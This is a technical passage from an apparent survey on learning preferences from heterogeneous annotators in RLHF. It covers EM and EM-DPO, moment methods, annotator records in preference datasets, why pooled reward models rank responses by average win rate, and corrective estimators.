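EM raises the likelihood until it reaches a stationary point, which may not be the global maximum. Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, note that EM converges to the true parameters if it starts close enough to them and the types are distinct enough, but they do not specify how close. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that EM is sensitive to its starting point and may stop at a saddle point.

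### What EM returns from one comparison each

When each annotator makes one comparison, the product in the E-step has a single factor. For one pair of responses, we can work out the steps of EM exactly. Suppose the first response wins 58% of comparisons and the developer fits a mixture with two types. The table shows what EM returns from four starting points.

| Starting point | First type returned | Second type returned |
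|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, win probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | 56%, with 0.93 | 44%, with 0.13 |
| Equal shares, win probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 | 50%, with 0.63 | 50%, with 0.53 |
| Equal shares, win probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 | 50%, with 0.58 | 50%, with 0.58 |
| Annotators sorted by their answer | 58%, with 1 | 42%, with 0 |

In each case EM stops after one round. The M-step makes the average win probability exactly 0.58, and the next E-step leaves every annotator's γ unchanged. All four results have the same likelihood, so the differences come only from the starting point.

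EM-DPO as listed starts with K identical copies of the original model and equal shares. Every γ is then 1/K, so every copy trains on the same weighted data and the copies stay identical except for any randomness in training. To make the copies differ, Chidambaram and colleagues start from K-means, a standard method that groups similar data points. Their separate clustering baseline applies K-means to numerical representations of annotators' preferred texts. When each annotator gives only one answer, grouping them by the text they chose can produce a result like the last row of the table, where people who choose by coin toss are split into two groups with no disagreement within either group.

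With five or more responses, the types that EM returns from single comparisons can be real, because the exact win rates determine the types for almost every two-type population. With enough data, the likelihood is therefore highest near the true population, but that point is hard to reach when nearby populations fit almost as well. Running EM from several starting points is a partial check. If the runs return different types with practically the same likelihood, the data can't support a choice between them. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because similar starting points can lead to the same wrong answer.

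### EM-DPO on opinion polls

The main experiment with EM-DPO gave each annotator many comparisons, unlike the personality experiment with two or three options. Chidambaram and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of poll results by country, to simulate 1,500 annotators for training and 400 for testing. Of these, 15% came from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35% from Pakistan. Each annotator answered 32 questions, which gave 48,000 training comparisons. The researchers drew each answer from the poll results for the annotator's country and picked another option at random as the rejected one.

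The table shows how often the models agreed with each country's choices and the reward margin averaged over the four countries. As in the personality experiment, each country's score comes from the model that suited it best.

| Training | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 1.03 |
| Clustering first | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% | 1.11 |
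| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% | 1.38 |
| Countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% | 1.11 |

EM-DPO had the highest reward margin for every country, but its average accuracy was only about half a percentage point above the single model's. Its accuracy was higher for Britain and Pakistan and lower for Indonesia and Mexico. If the standard errors are about three points, as estimated for the personality experiment, none of these accuracy differences is clearly distinguishable from chance.

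EM-DPO also had higher margins than models trained with the countries known, so Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it may have found structure within countries. Another possibility is that its models moved further from the original model during training, which can widen the margins without changing which response gets the higher reward. The published results don't report how many annotators the algorithm matched to the right country, which would test more directly whether it recovered the types.

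The simulation also departs from the usual assumption that the pairs an annotator sees don't depend on the annotator's type. Options that are popular in the annotator's country appear in more pairs, so the pairs themselves contain information about the country, which EM-DPO's E-step does not use. Given a pair, the annotator's choice still follows the Bradley–Terry model, with odds equal to the ratio of the two options' poll shares.

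Chidambaram and colleagues then trained a single model to limit how far it fell short, for any type, of the model trained for that type. Its largest shortfall was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for a uniform average of the four models. These shortfalls were calculated for the learned types, so they don't show whether the compromise is fair to the real groups.

### Matching moments

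The method of moments, which earlier recovered two types from three answers per annotator, also works on rankings. Here the moments are frequencies, such as how often each response comes first. Zhao and colleagues built such an estimator for two Plackett–Luce types and full rankings of at least four responses, and proved that it is consistent. In their simulations it was much faster than an EM algorithm and about as accurate. Nguyen and Zhang point out that nobody had shown how to extend it to more than two types.

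Tensor methods handle more types. For their algorithm, Oh and Shah show that in well-behaved cases the number of annotators needed to estimate the strengths to a fixed accuracy is of order

K^3.5 · n³ · (log n)⁴.

For two types and 100 responses, this expression is about 5 billion, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The bound assumes that each annotator answers only a few questions. In the paper's example with two types, the bound falls by a factor of about n log n (about 460 for n = 100 responses) if each annotator answers a fixed fraction of the pool.

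A guarantee of this kind gives a number of annotators that is enough for one algorithm, which may work with far fewer. The method of Wu and colleagues needs a number of comparisons roughly proportional to n instead of n³, but it needs more than three answers from each annotator. A developer with many occasional annotators would therefore choose a different method from one with a small permanent team.

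### A spectral start for EM

Nguyen and Zhang use clustering to choose a starting point for EM. Their data are full rankings, so each annotator supplies a result for every pair. The algorithm turns each ranking into a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per pair. It keeps the directions in which these lists vary most and groups the rankings with K-means. Within each group, it converts the win rates into log-odds and fits the rewards by least squares, since the log-odds should equal the reward gaps under the Bradley–Terry model. EM then refines the estimates.

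The guarantee assumes equally common types that differ on only L of the n responses, with rewards for those L drawn independently from a normal distribution. If L grows at least as fast as some positive power of n, the error in the starting point shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of rankings. If L is smaller, the bound includes a second term for misplaced rankings, which doesn't shrink with N. EM may still remove the remaining error, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

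On rankings of 100 films, the method predicted held-out rankings better than the two faster alternatives to exact EM, with an average log-likelihood of −325.9 compared with −329.6 and −331.5. It took about 3 hours, while the others took about 8 and 137. The method lost its speed advantage on small datasets. On rankings of ten kinds of sushi, it took 746 seconds, while the fastest alternative took 25 but made worse predictions.

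The film rankings fit such models more closely than real preferences do, because missing ratings were filled in with an algorithm that assumes a simple underlying structure.

The spectral start doesn't work when each annotator makes only one comparison, because the data then contain no correlations between answers from which to form groups.

### Choosing the number of types

Adding a type never worsens the best possible fit, so developers need a penalty or a separate test to choose the number of types. Nguyen and Zhang use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which subtracts half the logarithm of the sample size from the log-likelihood for each parameter. With n responses to compare, each additional type adds n parameters.

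BIC can miss real types when the signal is weak. In the earlier example, two equal types have win probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If everyone answers twice, a developer with 5,000 annotators would be about equally likely to select a model with one type or a model with two equal types, which has one more parameter. With fewer annotators, the developer would usually select one type. If each annotator made only one comparison, BIC would select one type for any population whose win rates fit a single Bradley–Terry model exactly, even if the annotators disagree.

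Chidambaram and colleagues instead compare numbers of types on validation data that contain many answers from members of each known group. They chose four types because reward margins peaked at four or rose only slightly beyond it, while accuracy showed no clear trend. This approach requires group labels for the validation data, and it may favour too many types. Each group's score comes from the best of K models, and the best of several noisy scores tends to rise with K, even if the extra models don't correspond to real groups. Memory use also limits the choice, because it grows in proportion to K.

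### Recent methods that use other information

There is still little statistical theory for these mixtures, which Fang and colleagues called "notoriously difficult to analyze" in September 2026. Recent work on RLHF mostly relies on annotator identities or adds another source of information.

*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) adopts the clustering approach of Park and colleagues, using K reward models as a compromise between one model for everybody and one for each person. This approach requires a separate set of comparisons for each annotator. EM-DPO can run on single comparisons, but its E-step can combine evidence about an annotator only if the developer knows which answers came from the same person. Liu and colleagues describe a personalised reward model by Lee and others (2026) that takes known information about the annotator as an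 input. Such a model can learn how preferences vary with that information without discovering hidden types, but it can't account for differences between people whose recorded information is the same.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response a mean reward and a variance. Comparisons alone don't identify these, so the paper adds two yes-or-no labels for each response, which record whether its underlying utility exceeds a lower and a higher threshold. It proves that these labels identify the mean and variance and gives finite-sample guarantees for estimating both. In the experiments, the labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the estimated disagreement depends partly on how well those models represent the annotators. A variance also doesn't show which people disagree, or whether the people who dislike one response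 also dislike another.

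## What RLHF can learn from preference data without annotator labels

A prompt in a preference dataset usually comes with two to four responses, while the theorem for two types needs at least five. Adding more prompts with four responses does not make up for this, even though the types' shares of the population are the same for every prompt. Each prompt supplies six win rates but introduces six unknown rewards (three for each type), and the share of the first type is one more unknown for the whole dataset. P prompts therefore give 6P win rates and 6P + 1 unknowns.

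| Responses per prompt | Win rates | Unknowns with two types |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | P | 2P + 1 |
| 3 | 3P | 4P + 1 |
| 4 | 6P | 6P + 1 |
| 5 | 10P | 8P + 1 |

With four responses per prompt, the dataset gives one fewer equation than there are unknowns, however many prompts it has. If the developer learned each annotator group's share from a separate survey, there would be as many equations as unknowns, but nobody appears to have proved that the equations would then have only one solution.

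One option is to model all prompts together. As Liu and colleagues explain, a reward model can score a response with a weighted sum of features that a language model computes from the text, such as the 4,096 numbers that represent a response in Mistral 7B. If both types' rewards are weighted sums of these features, there are 8,193 unknowns (two lists of weights and one type's share) regardless of the number of prompts. With enough prompts, there will be more equations than unknowns, even with only two responses per prompt. The other option is to group comparisons by annotator, which requires a record of who made them.

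### Annotator records in three datasets

*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised fine-tuning, notes that few datasets have the features that personalisation needs. The records vary widely across three public datasets. Anthropic HH contains judgments of how helpful or harmless a chatbot's answers are. PRISM contains conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries picked their favourite of four responses. Most of the figures below come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

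| | Anthropic HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator identifiers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Responses per comparison | 2 | Up to 4 at first, then 2 | 4 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

(Here a comparison means one set of responses shown together, so a single PRISM comparison can involve four responses.)

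Anthropic HH annotators made almost 1,500 comparisons each on average. That would be more than enough to find a few annotator types, but the public data don't show who made which comparison.

PRISM gives each participant a pseudonymous identifier, and the median participant made 19 comparisons, well above the three answers per person that can identify two types. But participants wrote their own prompts, so designs that rely on a shared pool of questions don't apply, and a developer still needs features to connect one person's comparisons with another's. Community Alignment has some shared prompts, but with ten annotators per prompt, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so a developer would have to pool data across these prompts as well.

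What RLHF can learn also depends on the form of the annotators' answers. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that PRISM's scores from 1 to 100 allow comparisons between all the responses, whereas Community Alignment records only the favourite and doesn't show how an annotator would order the three rejected responses. Treating each favourite as three ordinary pairwise wins can distort the win rates. In the earlier 60/40 population of short-lovers and long-lovers, 44% choose the short response out of three and 20% choose the medium one. Counting those choices as pairwise wins would make short beat medium 69% of the time, but short wins only 65% of the time when annotators see just those two.

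Annotator identifiers don't help if the responses don't differ on whatever divides the annotators. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 language models and found that, on average, only 15% of the sets contained a response that expressed traditional values. Two types of annotator that disagree about religion would have nearly the same choice probabilities on the remaining sets, so they would look like one type however many comparisons each person made. When the researchers instead asked a single model for four responses with diverse values, 60% of the sets contained a response that expressed traditional values.

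They then trained models towards particular values, using PRISM's prompts and a language model as the judge. The fine-tuned models beat the original about half of the time when trained on ordinary responses, and around 70–90% of the time when trained on the more diverse ones. Because the same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, the experiment shows how the choice of responses affects training, but not how well the models would satisfy people.

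### What a single reward model returns

Most developers fit one reward function r̂ to the pooled comparisons. At the best fit, no change to the reward of response i can raise the likelihood. If all pairs appear equally often, setting the derivative to zero gives

the sum over j of σ(r̂(i) − r̂(j)) = the sum over j of p(i, j).

The fitted model therefore reproduces each response's average win rate against the alternatives. Under the model, responses with higher fitted rewards have higher average win rates, so the fitted rewards rank the responses by average win rate. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this result in *Distributional Preference Learning* and identify the average win rate with the Borda count, a voting rule. Like voters under that rule, annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

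Shirali and colleagues show that DPO ranks responses in the same way, and they give an example in which the result pleases nobody much. Three equally common types judge summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it beats each of the others 50.3% of the time. Type B prefers the short summary to the medium one by 3, which is more than the combined amount by which A and C prefer the medium one. But the logistic curve flattens as gaps grow, so B's preference lowers the medium summary's win rate slightly less than A's and C's preferences raise it. The medium summary therefore gets the highest fitted reward.

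The ranking can also depend on how often the developer samples each response. In another example, there are three responses and two equally common types. The responses have rewards of 6, 1 and 4 for one type and 3, 9 and 4 for the other, so the second response has the highest average reward. Raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4%, while keeping the other two equally frequent, makes DPO rank the first response above the second. Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 opinion poll questions, using rewards estimated from the answers of different political groups. For 306 of the questions, some change in the sampling would alter the ranking by average win rate.

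Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the distortion in terms of annotators instead of responses. When rewards are linear and the feature differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the fitted weights point in the direction of a weighted average of the annotators' weights. An annotator's influence on that average is the mean of u(1 − u) over the pairs, where u is the probability that the annotator chooses the first response. This quantity is 0.25 for a pair where the annotator is equally likely to choose either response, and 0.0475 where the annotator has a 95% chance of choosing one of them, so annotators with strong preferences have the least influence.

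Sometimes the distortion doesn't change the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled reward model orders responses by average reward if annotators' deviations from that average are independent and identically distributed across responses, under a mild condition on their distribution. Annotator types with lasting tastes violate the independence assumption, because an annotator who likes one long answer unusually well is more likely to like the next one too.

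### Why anonymous comparisons don't reveal the average reward

Improving the fitting method would not solve the problem. For example, suppose 30% of annotators choose the first of two responses with probability 0.95 and the other 70% choose it with probability 0.307. Its win rate is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.307, or about 50%. The reward gaps are the log-odds of these probabilities, 2.94 and −0.81, and their population average is about +0.31. The first response therefore has the higher average reward, even though it wins only about half of the comparisons.

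Swapping the two responses in everyone's preferences leaves the win rate at 50% but changes the average gap to −0.31. Anonymous comparisons have the same distribution in both populations, so a method must choose the first response equally often in both, even though it is worse in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that this obstacle exists for every continuous choice curve, with two or more types and two or more responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved a version for annotators who never make mistakes.

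Even when the win rate isn't exactly 50%, it doesn't determine the average reward gap. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of annotators have a reward gap of 1 in favour of the first response, and the other 30% have a gap of 10 in favour of the second. The first response wins 51.2% of comparisons, although the average gap is 2.3 in favour of the second. Increasing the minority's gap from 10 to 100 raises that average to 29.3 but changes the win rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, because the minority already chooses the second response almost every time.

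If rewards are linear in known features, a developer can still recover the average, because other comparisons then provide information about the original pair. In the 30/70 population, suppose the two responses differ only in length and the developer writes a third one halfway between them. Linear rewards imply that the halfway response's reward gaps over the second response are half the original gaps, or 1.47 and −0.41. The two groups of annotators then choose it with probabilities 0.81 and 0.40, for an overall win rate of 52.4%. In the swapped population, the rate is 47.6%, so the developer can tell the populations apart using the new comparison, but not using the original one. Without linearity, the halfway response could have any reward, and its win rate would reveal nothing about the original pair.

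This is harder with a real reward model than the example suggests. Aouad and colleagues require feature differences to fill some region around zero, which they call the weakest known sufficient condition for identifying the average weights. With 4,096 features, the data must contain close pairs that differ in 4,096 independent directions. PRISM contains some relatively close pairs because, after the first turn of a conversation, both responses come from the same model. Kirk and colleagues found that such responses are more alike, and their scores closer, than responses from different models. But responses that are alike in most respects may differ in only a few directions.

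### What extra data would add

Keeping annotator identifiers takes none of the annotators' time, and a pseudonym is enough. Identifiers let researchers use several answers from one person together, as the designs that recover types from grouped data do. The main cost is recruiting people who will each make several comparisons. PRISM paid participants £9 an hour for a survey and conversations that took 70 minutes on average, or about £10.50 per person.

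A smaller step is to collect just two answers from each annotator. Shirali and colleagues use them to correct DPO. If g is the average reward gap on a pair and V is the variance of the gap across annotators, then

win rate ≈ σ(g) + ½ σ″(g) · V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function and measures how sharply the curve bends. Ordinary DPO leaves out the second term. Shirali and colleagues prove that no estimator in a broad class, which covers most practical learning methods, can consistently estimate V from anonymous comparisons. Two answers from the same person supply an approximation:

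V ≈ C / σ′(g)²,

where C is the covariance of the two answers, coded as 1 and 0, and σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. In practice, a separate model learns from each annotator's two answers how often they would both go the same way, so the developer need not repeat every question.

They tested the correction in a simulation with 40 possible responses arranged in a circle and three equally common types of annotator. One type's favourite response lay between the other two types' favourites, 10 steps from each. The best policy favours the two outer responses, but DPO favoured the middle one. With the correction at the strength the theory suggests, training favoured the outer responses, and stronger corrections brought the result even closer to the best policy. The simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so it is unclear how well the correction works on human answers.

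The correction is also only an approximation. The covariance on the pair is 0.087 in both the 30/70 population and its swapped version, so two answers per annotator can't show which response has the higher average reward. A third answer makes this possible, because 27.7% of annotators would choose the first response all three times in one population and 23.3% would in the other.

Repeated answers are useful only if people don't simply copy their first answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave scores 15 to 90 points apart to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. These cases show that some people give quite different answers the second time, but not how common this is, because the search selected for such discrepancies.

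If the developer knows everyone's type and the types are equally common, one annotator of each type can judge every pair. Shirali and colleagues prove that the average reward can then be learned from the unanimous judgments alone. With two types whose reward gaps are 4 and −1, both annotators choose the first response 26.4% of the time and both choose the second 1.3% of the time. The ratio is e³, so the log-odds that a unanimous choice favors the first response are 3, twice the average gap of 1.5. The method discards the other 72% of trials, in which the annotators disagree.

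That waste is hard to avoid because, with more than three types, any loss function that trains the policy directly and converges to the right answer must ignore every disagreement. A developer can use all the judgments by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results, but this requires more training and storage.

In a test with Llama-3-8B, Shirali and colleagues gave three simulated annotator types different preferences about response length. Training on unanimous judgments raised the reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the directly trained policy's agreement from 67.4% to 71.7%. These gains required labels from every type, so they are not evidence for the correction that uses only two answers.

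An abstain button shows who has no preference but not which types exist. Saravanan and colleagues prove sample sizes sufficient for choosing the right action with either repeated answers or the button, and these include 16 times as many pairs of repeated answers as answers with the button. They suggest collecting repeats only on a small calibration subset and using ordinary comparisons elsewhere.

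With side information, such as a survey of annotators, the developer can directly compare win rates between known groups, but this information may not capture the differences that affect annotators' choices. PRISM asked participants how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were to them, and later asked why they had preferred a particular response. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two sets of answers, and suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may have affected the results.

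| Addition | What it can reveal | Cost | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator identifiers | Types and shares, given enough answers per person | Recruiting people who answer several times | Questions or features must be shared |
| Second answer to the same pair | Lasting disagreement | One more answer | Average reward known only approximately |
| Third response | Opposite types | More reading | Depends on the logit rule |
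| Abstain button | Hidden non-answers | Fewer usable preferences | Does not identify types |
| Survey of annotators | Win rates of known groups | Survey time and privacy | Differences within groups stay hidden |
| Labels from every known type | Average reward | One answer per type for each pair | Developer must know the types |

### Assumptions in place of data

Some recent methods keep the anonymous comparisons but assume that people disagree only in certain ways. Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator assumes that people's rewards are symmetric about the average, so for every group that likes a response more than average, an equally large group likes it less by the same amount. It fits the reward function that agrees with as many individual choices as possible and ignores how lopsided the win rates are.

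If deviations from the average reward gap are symmetric, they cancel when that gap is zero, so the win rate is exactly 50%. Raising the average gap raises the win rate, so a response wins more than half of its comparisons with another exactly when its average reward is higher. This gives the order of the average rewards but not their sizes. If rewards are linear in features that vary enough, the order also gives the direction of the average weights.

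(The paper states the assumption separately for each response, but the proof needs the differences between responses to be symmetric too. Three equally common types could deviate from the average by −1, 0 and 1 on one response and by 0, 1 and −1 on another. Each list is symmetric, but the differences are −1, −1 and 2, and the win rate would be 47.3% with an average gap of zero.)

Symmetry holds if weights follow a normal distribution, a common choice in economics, but it fails for every population of two distinct types with unequal shares. This includes the 70/30 example that Aouad and colleagues use against standard RLHF. In that example, the sign estimator would also favour the first response, because it wins 51.2% of comparisons. The estimator would also choose the medium summary in the example with three lengths.

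The guarantee comes with slow convergence. The error in the estimated direction shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons. Methods that estimate the whole distribution of weights typically do much worse as the number of features grows.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini imitated 200 people based on their answers to a long survey, and judged 43,834 pairs of chatbot responses. The angle between the estimated and true average weights was 63° with standard training and 41° with the sign estimator. The sign estimator also reduced disagreement with the true average preference from about 12% to 8%. An EM algorithm with two types, which did use annotator identities, performed better than standard training but worse than the sign estimator. It did worse with three or five types than with two.

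The simulation did not impose symmetry, so this is some evidence that the method tolerates violations of symmetry, at least for people simulated by one language model. The summary of the ICML 2026 version, *The Sign Estimator*, also reports more accurate predictions on real human feedback. However, accurate predictions don't confirm that the method found the average reward, because populations with different average rewards can make the same choices.

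*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger assumption that all annotators agree on which response is better and differ only in how strongly they prefer it. The probability of a win is the average of σ(β · gap), where the strength β is always positive and follows a lognormal or gamma distribution learned during training. The method needs no annotator identifiers, but its assumption rules out groups with opposite preferences. If half of the annotators prefer short answers and half prefer long ones equally strongly, MixDPO can only model the result as a tie.

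Even if everyone agrees on the direction, comparisons alone can't determine the average strength, because only the product of β and the reward gap affects choices. Imai and colleagues report that MixDPO improved overall performance by 11.2 points with a small model, Pythia-2.8B. On PRISM, it also increased the margin between preferred and rejected responses when they weighted demographic groups equally. MixDPO may therefore be useful for training, but these results don't show that annotators differ only in strength.

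Siththaranjan and colleagues give each response a distribution of rewards and treat the rewards of two responses as independent draws. They tested this on Anthropic HH, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the response accounted for 89% of the variation in reward on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. The method thus detected the mix of criteria without access to the criterion behind each label. Its estimates of disagreement still depend on the assumed independence, because anonymous comparisons do not, in general, identify the variance between annotator types.

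### When the types don't matter

A developer doesn't need to know the annotator types if the aim is only to predict how the next annotator from the same population will choose, or to produce responses that win as many comparisons as possible. The win rates are enough, and the same model suits all populations that share them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses such rates, calculating the fraction of annotators who prefer each response in datasets with at least two labels per comparison.

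There is also a reason to prefer win rates to the average reward. The average reward gives extra influence to the 30% of annotators who choose the first response 95% of the time, whether they care more about the question than the others do or are just more careful. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Their main example nevertheless shows a harm that win rates can miss. A company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Training on the pooled comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which is slightly more convenient for most students but seriously harms those who needed the information.

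Win rates also don't show which response most people prefer. The win rate is 50% in both the 30/70 population, where 70% of annotators lean towards the second response, and the swapped population, where 70% lean towards the first. A developer who wants to follow the majority of people therefore needs more information than anonymous comparisons of that pair can provide.
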